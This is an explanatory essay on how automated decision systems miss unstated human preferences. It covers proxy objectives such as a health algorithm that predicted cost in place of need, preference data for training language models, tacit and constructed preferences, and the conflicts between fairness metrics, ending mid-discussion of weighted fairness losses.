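# Learning Unstated Human Preferences in Automated Decision Systems

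## What an automated system is told to optimise

An automated decision system is software that turns information about a person into a score, a ranking or a decision. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. A chatbot that advises someone on a tax form is also an automated decision system. For each system, someone has to define what counts as doing well in a form a computer can calculate. The resulting quantity, which the system is built to make as large or as small as possible, is called its objective. The people affected by the system usually care about more than the objective includes. They may want similar cases to be treated alike, or want a reason for a refusal. An implicit preference is something a person wants the system to respect that is missing from its written objective. Research on learning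 such preferences examines whether a system can infer them from what people judge, choose and do, and how far the results should be trusted.

### Data, model, objective, optimiser

Most current decision systems learn from examples, and training one requires data, a model, an objective and an optimiser. The data are past cases with known outcomes. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the description of a case into a prediction. The objective is the measure used to score the predictions. The optimiser adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to improve the score.

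A lender might use a model to predict whether each applicant for a personal loan would repay, then approve or refuse the application based on the prediction. The lender trains the model on old loans, using each borrower's income, debts, time in the current job and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. The model outputs a probability of repayment, p. Its training objective is a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake and which the optimiser makes as small as it can. A common choice, the logarithmic loss, assigns a penalty of −ln(p) if the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) if the borrower defaulted. If the model gave a borrower a 90 per cent chance of repaying, the penalty is about 0.11 if the borrower repaid and 2.30 if the borrower defaulted. The optimiser averages the penalties over all the old loans, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the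 average, moves it slightly, and repeats the process.

A reward function assigns a value to outcomes or actions, and the system tries to make the total as large as possible. Suppose a lender earns $500 from a repaid loan, loses $4,500 from a default and earns nothing from a refusal. If p is the probability that an applicant will repay, approving the loan makes money on average when 500p exceeds 4,500(1 − p), so the lender approves only applicants for whom p is above 0.9.

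An automated lending system will make two kinds of mistake. If repayment counts as the "positive" outcome, a false positive is an approved applicant who defaults, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. (Some credit models treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps the labels.) If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have an 88 per cent chance of repaying, about 88 of the refusals are false negatives. The lender never finds out which, because refused loans have no repayment record, and it loses only some interest. An applicant who needed the money for a car to get to work may lose much more, but the reward function doesn't include that loss.

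A consideration missing from the objective has zero weight, so the optimiser will accept any parameter change that lowers the loss, even slightly, however much it damages what was left out. Sometimes the omitted consideration is protected anyway because it correlates with the objective. For example, a model that predicts repayment well will also tend to screen out people whom the debt would have ruined. But that correlation depends on the data, and a theorem about omitted attributes shows that under certain conditions the damage eventually outweighs all the gains.

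### What the lender leaves out

The lender leaves out many things that people care about. Two applicants with the same income and record may get different answers because one lives in a district where past borrowers often failed to repay, though most people would want similar applicants to be treated similarly. Someone who went bankrupt nine years ago in a divorce, and has paid every bill since, may want a second chance, but the model's output favours giving one only to the extent that past loans suggest it would be profitable. Applicants also care about dignity. For instance, they may want to hear a reason they can act on, or may not want a lender to guess at their character from the time of day they shop. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on the labels that decision-support tools learn from, uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for a predictive model's incomplete reflection of factors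 that matter to people.

Even the part that the lender did write down, "repaid on schedule", is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people want. The borrower wants a loan that leaves the household better off, and a responsible lender presumably wants that too. But a borrower who kept up the payments by falling behind on the rent is recorded as a success.

### Cost in place of need

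A well-documented case of a proxy going wrong comes from American health care. Large health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this class score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm with access that outside researchers rarely get. They had its inputs, outputs and objective, together with the medical records of the patients it scored. Their main sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015, with 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The paper did not name the product, but the Star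 Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs), excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for enrolment. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's doctor received the file and decided whether to enrol them.

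The algorithm did well at its objective of predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But it was a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

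Both results hold because equally sick people did not cost the same. With the number of chronic illnesses held constant, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point instead to earlier research on transport, competing demands from work and child care, mistrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A better optimiser would not have helped because, given the gap, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", as they write.

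To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those marked for automatic enrolment rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly credits this rise to predicting illness instead of cost. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available when a prediction is made.

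A separate experiment shows the effect of changing the target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
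|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three labels would have been defensible, and the models trained on them differ by a few percentage points on the usual measures of predictive quality. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. A developer who compared the models on accuracy alone would have had little reason to suspect that the label mattered so much.

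Human review did not fix the problem either. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The paper reports a p-value of 0.83 for that difference, so even this small correction may be due to chance. Removing race from the inputs does not solve the problem, since this algorithm never used race and was still biased. In a later handbook, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and co-authors argue that a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever variables it uses.

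The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same pattern, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Publicly, however, the company defended the original model. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth demanding that it show the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied, as the Star Tribune reported, that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the researchers objected to the model precisely because it was designed to predict cost.

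The evidence on what has changed since is patchy. In a 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that several other insurers he had worked with all had cost predictors with the same bias, and thought that the same fix had worked there or could be expected to. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". Predicting cost more accurately does not solve the problem. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* presents a model that predicts spending far better than the formula it would replace. It places 15.8 per cent of Black beneficiaries in the lowest-cost tenth, close to the true figure of 16.0 per cent, whereas the older formula placed 10.1 per cent there.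 Cost may well be the right target for this model, which is designed to set payments, but a hospital that used it to rank patients by need would again be treating cost as a measure of need.

US law has moved in two directions. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) forbids health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", and requires them to look for tools whose inputs measure race, among other traits. The algorithm in the 2019 study had no such input, so providers might well have missed it in that search, although the general ban could still apply. In June 2026 the federal health department, HHS, confirmed that it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against race discrimination. But KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes another rule from that year, under which the department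 stopped treating disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without any proof of intent, as a test of discrimination under an older civil rights law. Obermeyer and colleagues had found this kind of effect, unequal but without intent. They also expected the mechanism to operate well outside medicine, for example in lending, where credit scores predict outcomes tied to income and so carry over existing gaps in employment and pay.

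### When people's ratings supply the objective

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, face this difficulty from the start because no dataset records which answers are good. They first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, using the same logarithmic loss that the lender uses. The resulting model writes fluent text that may not be useful to the person asking. Next, people read pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many of these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser shifts the parameters towards higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too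 far from the original model. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) contrasts this approach with "manually predefining the learning goal". The optimiser still raises a single number, which predicts what raters would prefer, and raters' preferences are themselves a proxy for what serves the user.

### Why things go unwritten

Sometimes a preference goes unstated because nobody thought of it. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer had the impression that the people who built the care algorithm wanted to do the right thing, and that the hospital staff who bought it were deeply committed to equity. Apparently none of them had checked whether a dollar of spending corresponded to the same amount of illness in Black and White patients. An oversight like this is easy to fix once someone points it out, but it took a research team with unusual access to the data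 to do so.

In other cases people know what is missing but are reluctant to do the work of writing it down. Sickness shows up in blood pressure, kidney tests, prescriptions and hospital stays, and turning all that into a label takes medical knowledge and a lot of labour, whereas the cost of care is a single variable that every insurer already has. When Obermeyer advised health organisations simply to list the algorithms they used and check how each performed, they all reacted with "Wow, that sounds like a lot of work." Similarly, the lender could follow its borrowers for five years to learn whether the loans left them better off, but it would need a good reason to pay for that.

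The hardest omissions are preferences that nobody could put into words, whatever the budget. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that there is "no single, precise way" to measure health, so even their improved labels are only better proxies. A loan officer may see at once that a particular refusal is demeaning and still be unable to state a rule that picks out exactly the demeaning refusals. Such preferences are tacit, meaning that people show them in their judgements but cannot fully spell them out. Asking the officer to try harder will not produce the rule, but recording the officer's verdicts on a few hundred refusals might.

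## What an implicit preference is

Whether a preference is implicit depends on the objective. If the objective scores two ways of running a system equally but someone affected by the system prefers one, the objective omits something that person cares about. In symbols, an objective J misses a preference for x over y when J(x) = J(y).

Suppose a lender can refuse an applicant with either a form letter or a letter that names the debt behind the decision. Both letters cost the same and bring in the same profit, so the lender's reward function gives them equal value, but the applicant would rather have the explanation. If the lender later adds a penalty for unexplained refusals, the applicant's preference stays the same, but it is no longer implicit because the reward function now includes it.

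Under this definition, the applicant may be able to state the preference, be unable to put it into words, or have formed no view until someone asked.

### Five cases

People sometimes know what they want but don't say it. A loan applicant who got an unexplained refusal last year knows that she wants a reason this time, but the application form has no box for it. Another applicant may keep quiet because he doesn't want the lender to know that he is hiding the debt from his employer. A box on the form would be enough for the first applicant, but the second would also need reason to trust the lender.

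People can state other preferences if asked. Most borrowers have probably never considered whether a lender should count a refused application against them when they apply again. A borrower who is asked may say no at once, explain why, and give the same answer a month later. But someone at the lender has to think of the question first.

A loan officer who recognises a demeaning refusal but cannot say what makes it demeaning has a tacit preference. Suppose she sorts a hundred refusal letters into demeaning and acceptable ones, sorts them the same way a month later, and finds that her colleagues mostly agree with her. She then writes down the best rule she can, but a clerk who follows it gets many of the letters wrong.

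A constructed preference forms only when a person is asked about it, and the wording of the question shapes it. Suppose someone is asked whether a lender should approve a loan to an applicant with a nine-year-old bankruptcy. They may say yes if they read that 88 in 100 such applicants repay, but no if they read that 12 in 100 default. Both answers rest on real considerations.

Finally, a person may give an answer without having a preference. The lender asks borrowers to rate the message "We have received your application" from 0 to 100. One borrower enters 70 because the form requires a number, and enters 20 the next time. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. A non-attitude is not an implicit preference, but in the lender's data the 70 looks like any other rating.

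A single answer rarely shows which case applies. Repeating the question some weeks later helps expose non-attitudes, and rewording it helps expose constructed preferences. The lender can look for tacit preferences by asking the person for a rule and checking it against their own verdicts. The boundaries are not sharp, since someone who works out an answer on the spot may hold to it from then on.

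### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and norms

A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. Both terms describe the evidence for a preference, whereas "implicit" means that the preference is missing from the system's objective. If a loan applicant says in a survey that she wants reasons for decisions, her preference is stated, but it remains implicit until the lender includes it in the system's objective. Choices can be ambiguous evidence. A borrower who pays a higher rate at a credit union where a person reads every file may prefer human judgement, or may simply live nearby. Using the only lender in town reveals very little about a borrower's preferences. People's statements can also conflict with their choices and ratings.

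A social norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow. It can conflict with what an individual wants. An applicant whose cousin works at the bank might want a favour and still agree that banks should not grant them. A system can use norms as a guide when it does not know someone's preferences, but it should not record the norms as that person's wishes.

Writing a norm down does not always settle how to apply it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. The disagreement fell when inspectors reviewed one another's work, but not when more rules were added.

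### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of tacit knowledge in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later divided it by origin. As Spangher and colleagues describe his work, somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, comes from dealing with the physical world and resides in the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in that group.

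The loan officer's sense of what makes a letter demeaning seems collective, since it depends on how people around her talk about money and failure, which changes over time. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch use the example of a genuine love letter. No fixed rule works for it because people keep revising what counts as one. A considerate refusal may have the same problem. Once every lender adopts the same sympathetic sentence, applicants will probably read it as boilerplate.

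People can name a quality, such as "demeaning", without having a rule for it. Spangher and colleagues report that two people examined texts that a trained model had rated much higher than a list of written criteria did, and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could spot these qualities but often found them difficult to describe further.

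### How much written criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of a shared preference people can put into words. Their dataset holds 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, divided into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. The judgements come from existing records, such as software maintainers' decisions to accept a code change, a machine-learning conference's choice of papers, editors' picks for a news homepage and readers' votes for short stories. This avoids the risk that a researcher's question creates the preference, although votes and citations also depend on attention and timing.

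For each task the researchers compared three ways of predicting which texts people preferred:

- Computer programs check things that have a definite answer, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- Written criteria, which a language model scores for each text, are added to the programs. One criterion for stories is that the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud.
- A full model, usually a language model with 8 billion parameters, trains directly on the texts and the judgements, and can pick up patterns that nobody has described.

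A program is a special kind of text, and a written summary of the data can't hold more information than the data itself, so in principle each method should do at least as well as the one before it. The "articulability gap" is what the full model predicts that the written criteria and programs together do not.

AUC measures success as the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people passed over. Guessing scores 0.5, so the share of the preference that the written criteria capture is (AUC of criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of full model − 0.5). For votes on short stories, the programs alone reached 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria captured 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 improvement over guessing, or 57 per cent.

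The table applies this formula to the AUC values that Spangher and colleagues list for the 28 tasks with a usable full model.

| Field | Tasks | Median share captured by written criteria | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 92% | 72–99% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Creative writing | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
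| Academic peer review | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

The paper's introduction describes humour inconsistently. It lists humour among the fields where people can articulate "only" 61 to 85 per cent of the preference, then calls it highly articulable. The figures support the second description, since humour is at the very top of that range, about level with law. Humour differs from the other fields in how little of the preference a program can check, a median of 30 per cent. (The figure of 34 per cent elsewhere in the paper is a share of what the criteria capture, not of the whole preference.) The humour results call for caution because the sample of joke votes left out every joke under 200 characters, which removed most of the jokes, and because the researchers call the result for moderators' removals of jokes, 96 per cent in the table, unstable.

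The gap also tends to be wider when more people take part in a judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Within peer review, written criteria captured 64 per cent of the preference behind a conference's spotlight selections, 61 per cent of that behind acceptances and 58 per cent of that behind citations. Spangher and colleagues connect this to Collins's idea of collective knowledge.

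The evidence for that connection is thin. The number of judges largely reflects the type of decision. For example, one person accepts an answer on a help forum, while a crowd votes on a joke. The features of the decision process that the researchers examined leave most of the variation between tasks unexplained. After seeing the results, the researchers also noticed that the gap averaged 30 per cent when people judged a whole work, such as a paper or a story, and 13 per cent when they judged an answer to a set problem.

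### Could the missing criteria simply be undiscovered?

The written criteria may have done worse only because the researchers failed to find the right ones. To reduce that risk, they used four automatic search methods. In one, a language model reads examples of preferred and rejected texts, describes what separates them, and then does the same with the texts that the resulting criteria misclassified.

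They then estimated how much further searching could raise the AUC, using capture-recapture, a technique ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If ecologists have already seen almost everything in their latest catch, few species remain to be found, and the same reasoning applies to criteria. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the estimated limit on further gains is G × μ ÷ (1 − μ). For example, if a round added 0.004 and half its proposals were new, the estimated limit is 0.004. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. The researchers tested it by cutting off past searches at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the limit every time.

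For short stories, increasing the number of written criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levelled off near 0.668. The full model might have relied on clues unrelated to quality, so the researchers also adjusted its scores for 70 suspect features, such as the density of short paragraphs. This lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the written criteria.

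The case is much weaker for peer review, the field with the lowest median in the table. For citations and spotlight selections, the estimated limit allows undiscovered criteria to add more than 0.05. For acceptance decisions, adjusting for suspect features lowered the full model from 0.777 to 0.654, below the 0.668 that the written criteria reached. Spangher and colleagues flag all three results in their appendix, but the main text presents peer review as one of the two fields with the largest gaps.

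Some of the gap also comes from combining groups that disagree. The 27 per cent in the table is for moderators' removals of posts from four online communities about books and long-form fiction. With all four communities pooled, the written criteria reached an AUC of only 0.606. Letting the weight of each criterion differ by community raised this to between 0.696 and 0.837. A similar adjustment did not help in eight other tasks. Still, a lender that pooled the decisions of loan officers from many towns could mistake disagreement between towns for a preference nobody can put into words.

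Another experiment suggests that the format of the criteria may be part of the problem. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing how readers had voted. A model trained only on those descriptions kept about 77 per cent of the full model's advantage over the written criteria. So a short prose description can capture much of what a fixed list of criteria misses, even if nobody can say which parts of the description matter.

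Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge "as a person holds it", because their method only rules out other explanations. No expert wrote criteria by hand for the study, and an expert might have captured more. Most tasks also record a single overall outcome for each text, so the gap may mix shared taste with differences between individual judges. People could well put some of it into words if someone asked them the right question.

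### When the answer comes before the preference

A loan officer who cannot explain her ratings may have a tacit preference or no preference at all. Researchers who study surveys and decisions have long examined the second possibility, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies their work to the ratings that developers use to train language models.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when a question comes up, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. In experiments Slovic published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher number when they had to rate both. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices although they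 convey the same fact.

The political scientist Philip Converse found a more basic problem in 1964. When people answered the same political questions again months later, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. Measurement artefacts occur when the rater misreads the text or misunderstands the task. Genuine preferences would include known, sayable and tacit ones.

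They propose four tests of consistency, in which the same person:

- rates the same item again later;
- rates the same content in different words;
- compares the same two items in the opposite order;
- rates different items that involve the same value.

None of these tests will reveal that two raters understand the question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent.

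The researchers tried the first test on *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and their 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. It links each person's ratings to their profile and stated preferences, and includes samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated identical answers to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

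| Kind of response | Example from one rater | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | An answer that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
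| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

These proportions cover only inconsistent ratings, not ratings in general. The researchers sorted those ratings partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so unsurprisingly they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. The paper is also unclear about how common inconsistency is. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 similar ones in this dataset, while an appendix reports 24,138 out of 43,933 at the same similarity threshold.

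The rewording test used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators in the United States rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. In three pairs of requests that a single researcher judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some annotators may have seen a real difference between these two requests.

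### What the 18.6 per cent means

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators with high inconsistency scores, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half therefore raises the overall average by only about half that difference, although the abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

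The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with using everyone, 17 verdicts flipped when the votes came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 when only from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent.

The inconsistency score is open to question. It measures how much an annotator's ratings vary across different requests on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to the variation in a random selection of that annotator's ratings. It does not use repeated ratings of the same request, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can look less consistent than one who rates the whole theme alike. The flips show that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but the annotators who were dropped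 may have had good preferences.

### Reading unstable choices as weak preferences

Inconsistent choices can still reveal a preference. If someone chooses the first of two options 75 per cent of the time, a model can treat this as a weak preference for the first. Economists and psychologists use random utility models for this, which assume that each option has an underlying value to the person, plus a random element that changes from one occasion to the next. The closer the two underlying values, the closer the choices come to an even split.

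Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences, where a person weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. They object that the same model would also assign values to responses with no preference behind them. An even split might come from someone torn between two important considerations, or from someone pressing buttons to finish the task. The lender would want to talk to the first person but could safely ignore the second.

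Random answers mostly dilute the data, and they tend to cancel out with enough raters. Answers that change with the question's wording do more damage. Suppose people approve of lending when they read that 88 in 100 applicants repay, but disapprove when they read that 12 in 100 default. A survey that always uses the first version will show strong support for lending, no matter how many people take part. Defenders of current practice point out that a more complex statistical model could account for wording, but that is possible only if the lender asked the question both ways.

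Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating about 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget and would catch the most erratic raters. They have not tested whether using the repeated items to filter or reweight ratings produces a better reward model.

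## Why fairness is hard to write as a loss function

A lender knows without a survey that applicants want fair treatment, but it doesn't know which formula for fairness to add to its objective. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness metrics, many of them incompatible with one another.

The argument that fairness resists the form of a loss function has four premises:

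1. An optimiser can only reduce a loss that it can calculate, so fairness needs a formula.
2. The leading formulas conflict, and in most real populations no useful system can satisfy all of them.
3. Choosing between the formulas, or giving each one a weight, is a value judgement that data cannot settle.
4. Some judgements about fairness may have no short formula.

Training requires a formula because the optimiser has to calculate whether a small change in a parameter improves or worsens the result. The other premises need more support. Even if all four hold, a lender can still put a fairness term in its loss function, but the term will reflect a moral position and may leave out part of what applicants mean by fairness.

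### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a lender's model flags the applicants it expects to default, and the lender refuses all of them. Count default as the positive outcome, as some credit models do. A false positive is then a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. Three common rules compare how the lender treats two groups, such as men and women:

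- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the lender to refuse the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds requires the same error rates in each group. The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the lender refuses. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of defaulters whom it approves.
- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If the model gives some applicants a 30 per cent chance of default, about 30 per cent of them should default, whichever group they belong to. The version for yes-or-no decisions is equal precision, also called predictive parity, which requires that the same share of refused applicants would have defaulted in each group.

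A calibrated score can still fail the precision test once the lender applies a cut-off, because the scores above the cut-off may be distributed differently in the two groups.

Demographic parity is the easiest of these rules to check, but a hostile lender could satisfy it and still discriminate. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. A lender could do the same by approving equal shares of two groups but choosing the applicants most likely to default from one of them.

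### How different base rates force a choice

A dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, drew wide attention to the conflict between these rules. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. She also proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally precise for both must have different error rates for each.

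The proof is a matter of counting. Take N loan applicants, of whom a share p would default. This share is the group's base rate. With a miss rate of FNR, the lender correctly refuses N × p × (1 − FNR) people. Precision, or PPV, is the share of refusals that are correct, so for every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the N × (1 − p) applicants who would have repaid gives the false positive rate:

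FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate, only the first factor can differ, and it depends entirely on the base rate. Suppose the lender has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A would default and only a fifth of group B would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
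| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and the lender refuses them | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8 |
| Miss rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 | 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |

The identity gives the same answers, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. A good payer in group A is four times as likely to be refused as a good payer in group B. Demographic parity fails as well, since the lender refuses half of group A and a fifth of group B.

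The lender can equalise the false positive rates only by lowering its precision or catching fewer defaulters. It could refuse another 120 good payers in group B, which would raise the false positive rate there to 0.2 and cut the precision to 0.5. Or it could refuse far fewer people in group A, keeping the precision at 0.8 while the false positive rate fell to 0.05, but it would then catch only 100 of the 500 defaulters in that group. The lender can avoid this trade-off only with perfect precision, because a lender that never refuses a good payer has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

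In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, the identity would put the false positive rate for Black defendants at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

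These calculations take the base rates as given. An arrest is only a proxy for a crime, so a difference in recorded reoffending may partly reflect where the police make arrests. Lenders also could not fill in the table above from their own records, because refused loans have no repayment history.

### Scores do not avoid the conflict

A lender can't avoid the problem by using probabilities in place of yes-or-no flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first is calibration within each group. The other two extend equalised odds to scores by requiring that people who would default get the same average score in both groups, and that people who would repay do too. The paper proves that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups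 have equal base rates.

For the core of the proof, let y be the average score of people who would default and x the average score of people who would repay. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p). Since x and y must be the same in both groups, p must be too, unless y = 1, in which case x = 0 and the prediction is perfect. For the two groups in the table, if defaulters average 0.7 in both, people who would repay will average 0.3 in group A and 0.075 in group B.

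Settling for approximate fairness offers limited help. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only when its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. More data helps only if it makes individual outcomes nearly certain, because the theorem holds even when the scorer knows the true probability of default for every set of characteristics. The result also applies to loan officers who score applicants by hand.

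Dropping a condition removes the conflict. A lender that gives up calibration can satisfy equalised odds, and Moritz Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do so while losing as little accuracy as possible. Switching to demographic parity does not avoid the theorem's conflict, because when base rates differ, demographic parity is incompatible with calibration. It is also incompatible with the two conditions on average scores, unless the scores fail to separate defaulters from good payers at all.

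### What a penalty weight commits the lender to

Neither proof shows which condition to give up, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a choice, but they do give a reason to value calibration. If a score of 30 per cent meant different default rates for men and women, a loan officer would have an incentive to treat them differently even when their scores were the same. A good payer in group A could object that calibration still leaves them with four times the risk of a mistaken refusal.

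A common compromise is to put accuracy and fairness into one loss function and give each a weight. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, write down a general version. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it comes to:

loss = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × FPR gap + b₂ × FNR gap)

FPR and FNR are the error rates for all applicants together, and each gap is the absolute difference between the groups' rates. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the gaps matter compared with the errors.

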